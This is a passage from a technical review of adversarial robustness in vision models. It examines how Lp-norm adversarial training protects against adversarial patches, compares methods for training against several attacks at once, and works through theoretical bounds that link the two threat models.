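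For L2 training, the nearest substitute for a patch test is a test with scattered pixels. *Sparse-PGD* attacked CIFAR-10 networks by changing any 20 pixels to any values. This reduced an ordinary network's accuracy to zero. Four L∞-trained networks kept 5.3% to 6.7% accuracy, four L2-trained networks kept 4.9% to 14.1%, and two L1-trained networks kept about 17%. The attacker could have arranged the 20 pixels as a small block, so these results are partly relevant to patches. They suggest that L2 training helps at least about as much as L∞ training against very small patches.

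*Sparse-PGD* attacked L0-trained networks with real patches, using two white-box attacks and a random search together. These networks had trained on changes to a limited number of pixels anywhere in the image. On CIFAR-10, with a 5×5-pixel patch, accuracy under attack was 1.7% for an ordinary network, 26.7% for an L0-trained one and 55.9% for a patch-trained one. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class version of ImageNet, the figures for a 14×14-pixel patch were 1.7%, 14.6% and 39.6%. L0 training thus clearly improved accuracy over ordinary training, but by less than half as much as patch training did.

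A small enough patch is one of the changes that an L0 budget allows, so *Sparse-PGD* isn't quite accurate when it presents the gap between L0 training and patch training as a sign that robustness doesn't extend to unseen kinds of change. On ImageNet-100, the L0-trained network kept 61.2% accuracy when the attacker could change any 200 pixels, but only 10.0% when the attacker had to arrange the pixels as two 10×10 squares, which cover at most 200 pixels. The second attacker has strictly fewer options, so the true accuracy under the first attack can't be much above 10% either, and the search for scattered pixels must have missed most of the successful changes.

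The training attack probably had the same weakness. It chose pixels individually and may rarely have grouped them into a solid block. If so, training included few patches, even though the threat model allowed them. This both supports and weakens the claim that Lp training protects in part. The L0-trained networks gained real resistance from training that probably contained few patches, but they lacked practice against patches, which the threat model did not provide merely by allowing them.

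### Most images still fall

The obvious objection is that protection this limited amounts to none. In Croce and Hein's tests, a patch covering 0.5% of the picture fooled the L∞-trained ResNet-50 on about four in five of the images it otherwise classified correctly, and DeiT-S on about two in three. Li and Ji's ImageNet tests showed that larger patches do more damage. On the detection task, the printed-style patch lowered AdvOD's score from 95.9 to 56.1. An attacker who can try several patches, or walk past several cameras, would succeed almost as easily against an L∞-trained model as against an ordinary one.

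This assessment of L∞ training as a defense against patches is hard to dispute. The usual reply is that it sets the wrong standard, because nobody designed L∞ training to stop patches, and the ordinary networks in the ImageNet tests had almost no accuracy under patch attack. A rise from 0.0% to 21.4% without any patches in training shows that the network learned something that carries over to them, whatever its practical value. A developer who trains a network to resist L∞ attacks also gets some resistance to patches without further work.

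The weight this reply deserves depends on the alternative. Compared with ordinary training, L∞ training looks useful on ImageNet and on Faster R-CNN. Developers who can train classifiers on patches have less reason to use it, since Wu et al. and Li and Ji both found that patch training protected better. The same doesn't hold for Faster R-CNN. A version that Li et al. trained on patches alone scored 35.4 against the printed-style patch, well below AdvOD's 56.1.

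Some of the remaining failures may also be unavoidable, because a patch can cover the detail that identifies an object. Croce and Hein's maps of how much damage a patch did at each position give slight support for this. On L∞-trained networks, the most harmful positions lay over the features that mark the object's class, a pattern that ordinary networks did not show. An attacker apparently has to interfere with the object itself to fool an L∞-trained network, but can often fool an ordinary one by placing a patch anywhere in the picture.

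Even so, the details a patch covers can explain only part of the lost accuracy. A 16×16-pixel square is small in a 224×224 image. Against squares almost that large on ImageNet-100, the patch-trained network in *Sparse-PGD* kept 39.6% accuracy, while the L0-trained one kept 14.6%. At least a quarter of the test images were therefore still recognizable with a patch on them, but the L0-trained network misclassified them.

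## The case for training on both kinds of attack

A third view holds that neither kind of training is enough alone, so a model should train on both. If a network resists patches best after training on patches, developers could train on patches alongside the faint changes they already use. Switching from one to the other would leave the model weak against a different attack, and an attacker can pick whichever works. The occlusion-trained models of Wu and colleagues, for example, resisted patches well but L∞ attacks badly.

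Tramèr and Boneh (2019) warn in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that an ensemble of two classifiers, each robust to one kind of attack, may be robust to neither. For example, if an ensemble averages the probabilities from a patch-trained model and an L∞-trained model, a patch might leave the first 60% sure of the right label but make the second 99% sure of a wrong one. The average would then favor the wrong label.

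Researchers often judge a single network trained on several attacks by its union accuracy, the share of test images it classifies correctly under every attack in the set. A network with 70% accuracy against L∞ attacks and 70% against patches can have a union accuracy of only 40% if the two attacks break different images. The gap can be large even when the attacks differ only in their norm. In *Auto-ART* (2026), which presents a tool for testing robustness, ten models from RobustBench scored an average of 23.5 percentage points lower on the worst result over several norms than on L∞ alone.

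### Four ways to combine attacks

Most methods for training on several attacks come from work on Lp norms. They update the weights as in standard adversarial training, but differ in which attacked images they use.

Worst-case training, which Tramèr and Boneh call the "max" strategy, runs every attack on each image and trains only on the result with the highest loss. Average training, their "avg" strategy, trains on all the results. If a patch raises the loss on an image to 2.0 and an L∞ attack raises it to 1.2, worst-case training uses only the patched copy, while average training uses both copies and lowers their mean loss of 1.6. Worst-case training directly targets an attacker who picks the best attack for each image, while average training uses every attacked copy the trainer has computed. Both need more computation with each attack added.

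Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, object that these strategies search each attack's region separately, although the attacker may use any of the regions. Their method, multi steepest descent, makes one joint search:

1. Start with no change to the image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values.
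3. Make one candidate step per norm. The L∞ step moves every value by the same amount, the L2 step follows the gradient, and the L1 step moves only the values with the largest gradients.
4. Project each candidate back into the budget of its own norm.
5. Keep the candidate with the highest loss and continue from there.

The candidates share one gradient calculation, so training with three norms takes about twice as much compute as ordinary adversarial training. Worst-case and average training take about three times as much.

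Picking one attack at random for each batch of images takes the least compute of the options, about as much as training on a single attack. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single lp-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, refined this method into E-AT, which switches between L1 and L∞ attacks and favors the one that the network is currently less robust to.

E-AT leaves out L2 attacks because training on L1 and L∞ attacks should cover them. A linear classifier that resists both L1 and L∞ attacks also resists every weighted average of the two. With the usual CIFAR-10 budgets of 12 for L1 and 8/255 for L∞, those averages include every change with an L2 norm up to about 0.61, which is more than the usual L2 budget of 0.5. Neural networks aren't linear, so for them this is only a rule of thumb.

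Croce and Hein compared the methods by fine-tuning a CIFAR-10 network, already trained against L∞ attacks, for three passes through the data. The union covers L∞, L2 and L1 attacks.

| Further training | L∞ accuracy | L1 accuracy | Union accuracy | Seconds per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.1% | 7.7% | 7.7% | 151 |
| Sampled | 43.5% | 47.4% | 41.0% | 161 |
| Average | 43.3% | 46.9% | 40.6% | 479 |
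| Worst case | 45.2% | 46.1% | 42.2% | 466 |
| Multi steepest descent | 44.9% | 47.2% | 42.6% | 306 |
| E-AT | 44.3% | 48.7% | 42.2% | 160 |

Each method raises union accuracy by more than 30 points, and the choice among them changes it by at most two. Maini and colleagues had found much larger differences when they trained CIFAR-10 networks from scratch, with union accuracies of 47.0% for multi steepest descent, 40.6% for average training and 34.9% for worst-case training. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, multi steepest descent again came first with 58.4%, but worst-case training beat average training by 42.1% to 34.9%. Both of these methods were also very sensitive to their settings on MNIST. Starting from an already robust network seems to remove most of these problems.

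These experiments didn't include patches, but worst-case, average and sampled training could add them without changing the method, because they require only an attack that returns an altered image. Multi steepest descent would also require a projection, which for a patch means undoing every change outside the mask. The geometric argument behind E-AT applies only to norms, so it doesn't justify leaving patches out.

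### A proof that robustness can conflict

All these methods assume that one network can resist several attacks. Tramèr and Boneh proved that in one simple setting it cannot. The setting has two equally likely labels, +1 and −1, and each example has one strong feature and d weak ones:

- The strong feature x₀ equals the label y with probability p₀, which is at least one half, and equals −y otherwise.
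- Each weak feature, x₁ to x_d, comes independently from a normal distribution with mean yη and variance 1, where η = α/√d for some positive constant α.

If d = 10,000 and α = 2, then η = 0.02. A single weak feature is almost useless, because its standard deviation is fifty times larger than its mean. But the sum of all the weak features has a mean of 200 or −200, depending on the label, and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the right label 97.7% of the time.

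A classifier that uses only the strong feature and one that uses only the sum of the weak features are vulnerable to different attacks. An attacker with an L∞ budget of 2η can spread the change across all the features, moving each by 0.04. This hardly affects a strong feature of 1, but it lowers the average sum from 200 to −200, and the sum classifier's accuracy falls to 2.3%. An attacker with an L1 budget of 2 can instead concentrate the change on the strong feature, turning it from 1 into −1 and defeating the classifier that uses it. The same budget applied to the weak features lowers the average sum only from 200 to 198.

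Tramèr and Boneh proved that however a classifier combines the features, the average of its error rates under these two attacks is at least one half. A classifier that always outputs +1 has an average error rate of exactly one half.

The two attackers can make examples with opposite labels indistinguishable. The spreading attacker can shift the weak features of examples labeled +1 until they center on −η, while their strong feature is still +1 with probability p₀. The weak features of examples labeled −1 already center on −η, and the concentrating attacker can reverse their strong feature so that it is also +1 with probability p₀. The two groups then have exactly the same distribution, so a classifier answers +1 equally often for both. Those answers are right for the first group and wrong for the second, so the two error rates add up to 1. The same holds with the labels swapped.

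A second theorem pairs L∞ attacks with small rotations and translations, which can hide the strong feature by moving it to one of N positions. The bound in this case approaches one half as N grows.

Both theorems concern Lp and spatial attacks, so they apply to patches only by analogy. The analogy is close within the model, because the concentrating attacker described above changes only one feature, as a patch over that feature would. More importantly, the conflict depends on there being just one strong feature, and photographs can have several. With five independent strong features, each right 90% of the time, a majority vote would be unaffected by the faint change and would still be right 92% of the time after an attacker reversed any one of them. A photograph of a dog similarly shows a head, legs and a tail, and a small patch can't cover them all. Tramèr and Boneh caution that distributions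 like theirs are much simpler than real data.

### What the conflict costs in practice

Tramèr and Boneh also measured the trade-off on CIFAR-10, with budgets of 4/255 for L∞ and 2000/255, or about 7.8, for L1. A network trained only on L∞ attacks kept 71.0% accuracy under those attacks, and one trained only on L1 attacks kept 66.2% under those. If the two kinds of robustness didn't conflict, one network could match both scores and reach a union accuracy of 66.2%. Worst-case training produced a network with 65.7% accuracy under L∞ attacks, 62.5% under L1 attacks, and a union accuracy of 61.1%. For L∞ attacks together with rotations and translations, the best union accuracy was 65.7%, compared with the 71.0% expected if there were no conflict.

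The loss in accuracy is therefore about five points, far less than in the theorem. Joint training raised union accuracy over L∞ and L1 to 61.1%, from 16.4% for the L∞-trained network, although L1 training alone had already reached 53.1%. Limited data may explain part of the lost accuracy. The jointly trained networks reached 100% accuracy on their training images, so their errors on new images came from failing to generalize. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that the networks memorized more because they failed to find features robust to both attacks.

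Joint training did worse on MNIST, where the best joint network had a union accuracy of 52.4% over three norms, while each specialized network kept at least 71.8% against its own attack. Part of the problem was that the networks learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold. This blocks L∞ attacks but also hides the gradients that L1 and L2 attacks follow, so the training attacks became too weak for the networks to learn much from them.

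An attacker can also combine two kinds of change in the same image. Tramèr and Boneh tested an attacker who splits one budget between two attacks, for example using half the L∞ budget and half the L1 budget. Accuracy fell from 61.1% to 58.0% when the attacker combined these two norms, and from 65.7% to 56.0% when the attacker combined L∞ changes with rotations and translations. Someone who adds a faint change to a patched image can use both at full strength, so a model's union accuracy may overstate its resistance to them. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) reports training networks to resist combined L∞ and spatial attacks. Its best method still did worse than specialized models in every setting except one combined attack.

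### Separate normalization for each kind of attack

Lo and Patel (2020), in *Defending Against Multiple and Unforeseen Adversarial Videos*, trained video action classifiers on both L∞ attacks and attacks that freely change the pixels inside a rectangle. Training on one attack protected a classifier against that attack and somewhat against similar ones, but typically not against the other kind. Training on both improved robustness more broadly but lowered accuracy on clean videos.

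They attribute this loss to batch normalization, a layer that rescales the signals inside a network by their average and spread. Clean, slightly changed and patched inputs produce different averages, so a single set of statistics fits none of them well. Their method, MultiBN, shares one network but uses separate normalization layers for each of the three kinds of input. A small selector module estimates the kind of input and weights the layers accordingly. *Towards Defending Multiple ℓp-norm Bounded Adversarial Perturbations via Gated Batch Normalization* (2020) also bases its defense on batch normalization, but only for L1, L2 and L∞ attacks.

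Lo and Patel report that MultiBN was both more robust and more accurate on clean videos than earlier joint training. This is good evidence that training can combine the two threats, but they placed the rectangles at random instead of searching for the most harmful position, which makes a weaker attack than the one Wu and colleagues used. Also, a video with both a patch and a faint change fits neither attack branch, so the selector may have no good option.

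### A patch and a faint change in the same image

Composite training deals with this last case directly, because each training image can carry both changes. Li and colleagues, whose L∞-trained person detectors did unexpectedly well against patches, developed the method for object detectors under the name PBCAT. It builds a training image as follows:

1. For each object, decide with a probability of one half whether to add a patch.
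2. Place a square patch at a random position near the center of the object's box. Its side is √2/5 of the box's diagonal, so on a square box it covers 16% of the area.
3. Divide the patch into 64 smaller squares and calculate the average size of the loss gradient in each.
4. Keep the 32 squares with the largest gradients, where a change should affect the loss most, and discard the rest.
5. Add a change of at most 4/255 to every pixel of the image.

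Placing the patch at random prevents the detector from using it as a clue to where the box lies. Choosing squares by gradient avoids the slow search over positions in earlier patch training, which would have to run separately for every object. The training also saves time by using each batch eight times and computing the gradients for the weights and the attack in the same calculation. Training Faster R-CNN this way took 44 hours on eight graphics cards, compared with 34 hours for L∞ training alone.

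Li and colleagues first considered training on larger patches, because adversarial clothing covers most of a person. But robustness fell when they doubled the patch's side length, perhaps because the patch destroyed too much of the object. A faint Lp-norm perturbation covers the whole image while leaving the object recognizable.

They then removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. The table gives AP50 for person detection with Faster R-CNN and includes the undefended detector and the L∞-trained AdvOD for comparison.

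| Training | Printed-style patch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| L∞ only (AdvOD) | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| Patch only | 35.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Patch and faint change | 72.8 | 24.9 | 19.5 |
| Full method | 77.6 | 63.3 | 56.4 |

(For the full method against AdvTexture, their main comparison gives 60.2.)

The results against the printed-style patch are the strongest evidence for training on both kinds of attack. The detector trained only on patches did slightly worse than the undefended one. L∞ training alone reached 56.1, and the two together reached 72.8. Accuracy without an attack was only slightly lower, at 95.4 for the full method compared with 96.2 for the undefended detector.

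On the clothing attacks, the combination with plain square patches did worse against both textures than L∞ training alone, by 20 points on AdvCaT. Tramèr and Boneh's work would predict much the same loss, and only choosing the squares by gradient turned it into a gain. The results are also sensitive to how many squares are kept and how they are chosen. When Li and colleagues kept 30% or 70% of the squares instead of half, the score against the printed-style patch dropped from 77.6 to 51.3 or 63.0, respectively, and keeping a random half gave 59.0. They report no spread over repeated training runs, and they compared these settings on the same three attacks that they used for the final results, so the true advantage is probably somewhat smaller than the table shows.

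The full method's benefit also varies between detectors. Against the printed-style patch on FCOS, the full method scored 58.0, L∞ training 29.9, and no defense 53.9. On DN-DETR, a transformer-based detector, the scores were 56.3, 23.5, and 2.4. Against the small patches on MS-COCO objects, the full method beat L∞ training by seven points on Faster R-CNN but by only about one on FCOS and DN-DETR. The attacks seem to have worked properly, since each of the three composite-trained detectors did worse against patches made for it than against patches made for the other two. That would be unlikely if the white-box attack had been failing.

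### Why patches alone failed

The patch-only result is surprising because patch training worked well for classifiers. One likely cause is that Li and colleagues let a training patch change each pixel value by at most 64/255, a quarter of the range, while the printed-style patch in the test had no such limit. A training patch could turn a black pixel dark gray but never white, and some of the object would usually remain visible through it. By the strict definition, the detector trained on a strong L∞ change confined to a small area, not on an adversarial patch.

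The limit on patch strength can't be the whole explanation, because Li and colleagues give the same limit for the full method, which scored 77.6. They argue more generally that a detector trained only on small patches overfits to them, and that the faint change prevents this. That is plausible, but separating overfitting from the effect of the limit would require a test with training patches of unlimited strength.

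The backbone each detector started from could also affect the comparison. *PBCAT* starts from the same kind of adversarially trained backbone as AdvOD. *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* (2023), which introduced AdvOD, argues that such backbones matter more for robustness than the detection-specific parts. Li and colleagues describe the backbone as part of their standard recipe, so all versions in the comparison probably shared it, but they don't state this for each one. If the patch-only detector lacked it, the increase from 35.4 to 72.8 would not isolate the effect of the faint change.

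The backbone probably explains little of that jump, though, because MTD, the L∞-trained detector without that backbone, did almost as well as AdvOD against the printed-style patch.

The result is therefore better evidence about this recipe than about patch training in general. *IPG* also trained a detector on patches but not faint changes, and reports very high accuracy on the patches used in training. But it prepared those patches in advance, pasted them at random onto 2,345 training images, and did not recompute them as the detector changed, so this isn't adversarial training in the strict sense. Doing well on familiar patches is also much easier than resisting new ones.

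Li and colleagues leave a larger gap in the evidence by reporting no L∞ attack on the composite-trained detector. The detector probably resists such attacks fairly well, because its training included L∞ changes of up to 4/255 and largely followed the recipe for AdvOD. But in the CIFAR-10 tests of Tramèr and Boneh and of Croce and Hein, every network trained on L∞ attacks together with other attacks lost between one and seven points of L∞ accuracy. *PBCAT* shows that adding faint changes to patch training gives much better protection against physical attacks, but it has not been shown that the same detector resists both patches and L∞ attacks.

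### Recent multi-attack training

Most newer work on training against several attacks still leaves patches out. *S2O* (2026) extends an existing multi-norm training method with a term based on statistics of the network's weights. It reports the best union accuracy to date on CIFAR-10 at two sets of budgets, but the union covers only L1, L2 and L∞ attacks.

*The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) presents a collection of images with adversarial patches and natural noise, and a classifier meant to withstand both. It leaves the other kind of attack, faint changes optimized by an attacker, to future work. Such changes are much harder to resist than random noise.

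Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) train on the widest range of attacks in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*. They use 21 attacks, of which three have Lp budgets and 18 are "semantic", such as artificial fog, blur and compression damage. None is an adversarial patch. Their method, CAS, is a form of sampled training that treats the choice of attack as a bandit problem, which involves choosing repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. CAS is more likely to choose an attack if the loss under it has been falling quickly, or if the losses under other attacks fell after it was used. A bonus for rarely used attacks keeps all of them in use.

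On CIFAR-10, CAS reached an average accuracy of 51.8% under attack, compared with 51.4% for plain random sampling and 51.5% for average training. These differences are tiny, but CAS took about 40 minutes while average training took about 13 hours, because average training runs all 21 attacks at every step. The scores are weighted averages, which can hide a serious weakness to one attack that union accuracy would reveal.

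Wang and colleagues also measured how training on one attack affects resistance to the others. Starting from an L∞-trained network, further training on Lp attacks improved resistance to most semantic attacks, while training on most semantic attacks weakened resistance to Lp attacks. Training on one attack after another failed because the network lost its robustness to the earlier attacks. When they mixed the attacks and gradually added more types, average robustness rose, but robustness to Lp attacks declined slightly and steadily. Such a mixture could include patches with little extra training time. If patches behave like the semantic attacks, including them would somewhat reduce Lp robustness.

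## How far a patch lies outside the set an Lp-trained model has seen

Wu and colleagues attribute the weakness of L∞-trained models against patches to a mismatch between threat models. The two sets of attacks do differ, but that alone doesn't show that protection must fail, because a model can resist attacks it wasn't trained on. How far a patch lies outside an Lp budget depends on the norm. For a simple enough classifier, one can also calculate exactly what resistance to one attack implies about resistance to the other.

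### The size of a patch in each norm

In a uniform mid-gray image, where every pixel value is 0.5, an attacker can move any value by up to 0.5 in either direction. This example illustrates the arithmetic and is not a result about neural networks.

On CIFAR-10, an L∞ attack that uses its whole budget of 8/255 changes each of the image's 3,072 values by about 0.03, for a total change of 96. An 8×8 patch that changes each of its 192 values by 0.5, which is 16 times the budget, makes the same total change in a sixteenth of the area.

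A 224×224 ImageNet picture has 150,528 values. An L∞ attack that changes every value by its full budget of 4/255 makes changes that total 2,361. A 16×16 patch changes each of its 768 values by 32 times that budget, but its changes total only 384, about a sixth as much.

The table compares both patches with the budgets that Croce and Hein used for the three norms in their E-AT experiments.

| Norm | 8×8 patch on CIFAR-10 | Budget | Ratio | 16×16 patch on ImageNet | Budget | Ratio |
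|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 0.5 | 8/255 | 16 | 0.5 | 4/255 | 32 |
| L2 | 6.9 | 0.5 | 14 | 13.9 | 2 | 7 |
| L1 | 96 | 12 | 8 | 384 | 255 | 1.5 |

The ImageNet ratios for L1 and L2 are less settled than the others because researchers use different budgets. Croce and Hein's later comparison of network designs used an L1 budget of 75, which would make the L1 ratio about 5.

Shrinking a patch doesn't bring it within the L∞ budget. On CIFAR-10, turning a single pixel from gray to white is 16 times that budget, and it also exceeds the L2 budget of 0.5. Some patches do fit within the L1 budgets. A budget of 12 is enough to turn eight CIFAR-10 pixels from gray to white, and 255 is enough to do the same to a 13×13 square on ImageNet. L1 training may therefore have included something close to a small patch, if the training attack ever concentrated its changes in adjacent pixels.

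If how far a patch exceeds the training budget matters, L1-trained models should resist small patches best. Croce and Hein attacked CIFAR-10 networks that shared one architecture, using 5×5 patches placed anywhere in the image and frames one pixel wide. The ratios below use the gray image again and assume that the frame covers the 124 outermost pixels.

| Training | Patch size ÷ budget | Accuracy under patch | Frame size ÷ budget | Accuracy under frame |
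|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 8.1% | – | 2.6% |
| L∞ | 16 | 21.6% | 16 | 26.2% |
| L2 | 9 | 25.0% | 19 | 17.7% |
| L1 | 3 | 41.3% | 15.5 | 21.1% |

The L1-trained network has the lowest ratio of the three on patches and does far better on them than the others, while the L2-trained network has the highest ratio on frames and does worst on them. The gap between L∞ and L2 training on patches could be chance, because each figure comes from 1,000 images. The L1-trained network also does worse on frames than the L∞-trained one, although their ratios are almost equal. Still, the results follow the ratios more closely than we would expect if training with any norm protected equally well.

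*Sparse-RS* provides a similar comparison with scattered changes. Its attack altered 24 single color values of a CIFAR-10 image. On the gray image, these changes sum to 12, the L1 budget. An L1-trained network kept 61.7% accuracy, close to the 60.3% that Croce and Hein report for what appears to be the same network under L1 attacks. An L2-trained network kept 36.6%. Most of the advantage of L1 training disappeared when the attack could alter 24 whole pixels, or 72 values, which is three times the L1 budget. The L1-trained network then fell to 19.0% and the L2-trained one to 14.3%.

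Distance from the training set therefore seems to matter, but it can't be the whole explanation. The L∞-trained network kept 21.6% accuracy against patches 16 times over its budget, compared with 8.1% for the ordinary network.

### What L∞ resistance implies for a linear classifier

A linear classifier computes a score w·x + b, where w holds one weight for each pixel value. Let a positive score mean the right label. An L∞ attacker does the most damage by moving every value by ε against the sign of its weight, which lowers the score by

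ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁.

Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, derive the same term. A patch on a region S of the gray image moves each value inside S by 0.5 and leaves the others alone. It lowers the score by

0.5‖w_S‖₁,

where w_S contains only the weights inside S. The patch does more damage than the L∞ attack when

‖w_S‖₁ / ‖w‖₁ > 2ε,

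that is, when its region holds more than a share 2ε of the total weight. The threshold is 6.3% for CIFAR-10 and 3.1% for ImageNet. The 8×8 patch covers 6.25% of a CIFAR-10 image, and the 16×16 patch covers 0.5% of an ImageNet one.

If the classifier weights all parts of the picture equally, the CIFAR-10 patch does almost exactly as much damage as the L∞ attack, and the ImageNet patch does about a sixth as much. Such a classifier could resist these patches because it resists the L∞ attack, even though they change each value they cover by far more than the budget allows.

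If all the weight is instead under the patch, the patch does 16 times the damage of the L∞ attack on CIFAR-10 and 32 times on ImageNet. These are the L∞ ratios from the first table. The other ratios in that table are also upper limits on the patch's damage relative to an Lp attack, because by Hölder's inequality a change δ lowers a linear score by at most ‖δ‖p‖w‖q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1, while the best Lp attack lowers it by ε‖w‖q. The 8×8 patch can therefore do at most 14 times the damage of an L2 attack and 8 times that of an L1 attack.

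An ordinary classifier can reach the ImageNet threshold. Suppose it ignores the background and weights every part of the object equally. If the object fills less than about 16% of the image, a 16×16 patch on it does more damage than an L∞ attack on the entire image. Ignoring the background is usually desirable, but here it makes the patch stronger relative to the L∞ attack.

Real photographs aren't gray, which adds a term. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, compute guarantees by tracking the lowest and highest value that each unit of a network can take. Pixels under the patch range from 0 to 1, and all others stay fixed. Applied to a linear score, their bound implies that the patch lowers it by

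w_S·(x_S − 0.5) + 0.5‖w_S‖₁.

The first term measures how much the covered region was adding to the score, compared with plain gray. A patch over strong evidence for the right label replaces it with evidence against that label, so it can lower the score by up to twice as much as it does on the gray image. If the covered pixels already count against the right label as much as they can, the patch cannot lower the score further. An L∞ attack can weaken the evidence but cannot erase it as a patch does.

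In the ImageNet tests of Croce and Hein, every L∞-trained network did worse under a 16×16 patch than under the L∞ attack. In a linear classifier with evenly spread weights, the same patch on a gray image would do only a sixth as much damage as the L∞ attack. Covering useful evidence could at most double that to a third. The rest of the damage to the tested networks must come from sensitivity concentrated in small regions, from their nonlinear response to large changes, or from both.

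### From patch resistance back to L∞ resistance

The reverse calculation starts by tiling the image with N patches that don't overlap. An 8×8 patch fits 16 times into a CIFAR-10 image, and a 16×16 patch fits 196 times into an ImageNet one. No tile holds more weight than the heaviest tile, so ‖w‖₁ is at most N times that tile's weight. On the gray image this gives

L∞ damage ≤ 2εN × damage of the worst patch.

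The factor 2εN is about 1.0 for CIFAR-10 and 6.1 for ImageNet. A linear CIFAR-10 classifier that resists every 8×8 patch on the gray image must therefore resist L∞ attacks up to 1/32, or 7.97/255, which is almost the usual budget. On ImageNet, the same reasoning guarantees resistance only up to 1/392, or about 0.65/255.

For linear classifiers on small images, patch resistance is the stronger property. A classifier that resists the L∞ attack may still face a patch that does 16 or 32 times as much damage, whereas for one that resists all patches, an L∞ attack can do only about 1 or 6 times as much. This advantage depends on the patch being large relative to the image, because a smaller patch means more tiles and a weaker bound.

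This also fits Tramèr and Boneh's Gaussian model, in which robustness to spread-out changes conflicts with robustness to concentrated ones, since the tiling bound allows both kinds of failure when N is large.

### Guarantees across norms

Published theory about carrying protection between norms mostly concerns guarantees. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial lp-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, ask what follows if a classifier never changes its answer under any L1 or L∞ attack within budget. Their first result needs no assumption about the classifier. Every change outside both budgets has an Lp norm of at least

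(ε∞^p + (ε₁ − ε∞)^p / (d − 1)^(p−1))^(1/p),

where d is the number of values in the image. With the usual CIFAR-10 budgets, this guarantees resistance to L2 changes up to only about 0.22. For a linear classifier, the weighted-average argument behind E-AT raises the L2 figure to about 0.62. The larger figure doesn't shrink as images gain pixels, whereas the smaller one does.

A ReLU network divides the space of images into regions and is linear within each one. Croce and Hein therefore trained networks to keep each training image far from the decision boundary and from the edges of its region, in both L1 and L∞ distance. On CIFAR-10, with small attack budgets, they proved that the resulting network's error was at most 64.6% over L1, L2 and L∞ attacks together. For networks trained with a single norm, the best provable limit was 98.0%.

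However, the lack of a guarantee is weak evidence that an attack would succeed. The strongest attacks in the same test caused 52.5% error on an L∞-trained network and 63.8% on the network with the guarantee. The L∞-trained network may well have been more robust, although nobody could prove it.

The theorem for linear classifiers is of little use against patches, because resistance to L1 and L∞ attacks does not guarantee resistance to a patch. Suppose a classifier uses only the 192 values under an 8×8 patch, with weights of equal size whose signs make every change by the patch lower the score. The patch lowers the score by 96 units, an L1 attack by 12, and an L∞ attack by 6. No average of the L1 and L∞ attacks can lower it by more than 12, so the patch lies far outside the guarantee. On ImageNet, the 16×16 patch lowers the corresponding score by 384, compared with 255 for the L1 attack and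 12 for the L∞ attack, so it also lies outside the guarantee, though fairly close to it.

### Smaller gradients

The simplest possible explanation for partial protection is that Lp training makes a network less sensitive to its input in general. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) shows that the linear formula holds approximately for any network when the changes are small, with the gradient of the loss in place of w. An L∞ attack therefore raises the loss by about ε times the gradient's L1 norm. To the same approximation, training on a mix of clean and attacked images is equivalent to penalizing that norm.

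They tested this on small convolutional networks for CIFAR-10, some trained on L∞ or L2 attacks and others trained with a direct penalty on the gradient. The average L1 and L2 norms of the gradient fell together, almost along a straight line, whichever method they used. They say this suggests that "protecting against a given attack-norm also protects against others".

For a patch, the same approximation gives

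damage ≈ 0.5 × (share of the gradient under the patch) × (L1 norm of the whole gradient).

L∞ training lowers the total gradient. If the patch's share of that gradient stayed the same, a patch would do half as much damage to a network with half the total gradient, even if the network had never seen a patch. This is probably part of why L∞-trained networks do better than ordinary ones. But the test attacks of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues moved each value by at most 0.5% of its range, and a patch on a gray image moves values a hundred times as far. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence that protection carries over between faint attacks than that it carries over to patches.

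Network design may also affect how well a model resists attacks it wasn't trained on. Croce and Hein replaced the first layer of a ResNet-50 with one that cuts the picture into separate blocks. With L∞ training, this change raised accuracy under L2 attacks from 16.7% to 35.4% and hardly affected accuracy under L∞ attacks. They conjecture that the new layer reduces the number of dimensions the network works with. In d dimensions, the L2 norm of a change can be up to √d times its L∞ norm, so fewer dimensions would make the two threat models more alike.

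The block layer helps less against patches than against L2 attacks. In the longer training runs, a ResNet-50 with the block layer and one other modification had 34.3% accuracy under L2 attacks, compared with 19.2% for the retrained standard version, but their accuracies under patches differed by less than a percentage point. Across all seven L∞-trained networks, the four with the highest L2 accuracy also had the highest patch accuracy. The carry-over of robustness to L2 attacks and to patches may therefore share a cause, though the block layer alone doesn't seem to be that cause.

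### More concentrated gradients

L∞ training may also raise the other factor, the share of the gradient under the worst patch. In a linear classifier, the training loss contains the term ε‖w‖₁, which resembles the lasso penalty used to push small weights to zero. Chalasani and colleagues prove, under some assumptions, that a training step on L∞ attacks shrinks a weak feature's weight on average, and shrinks it more the further ε exceeds the feature's strength. They also found that L∞-trained deep networks base their answers on fewer pixels than ordinary networks.

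*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to networks with one hidden layer, using a training objective closely related to adversarial training. In the limit where the data and the network grow and the budget shrinks toward zero at a suitable rate, training selects, from the most accurate classifiers possible, one that minimizes a combination of complexity and the average L1 norm of the gradient. An L1 penalty favors gradients with many entries near zero. Gradients were both smaller and sparser after L∞ training in the paper's experiments.

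Smaller, sparser gradients could make a patch either more or less damaging, because a smaller total gradient reduces the damage, while sparsity can concentrate more of that total under the patch. If L∞ training halved the total gradient but tripled the share under the worst patch, the patch would do 50% more damage. If it halved the total but raised the share by only half, the damage would fall by a quarter.

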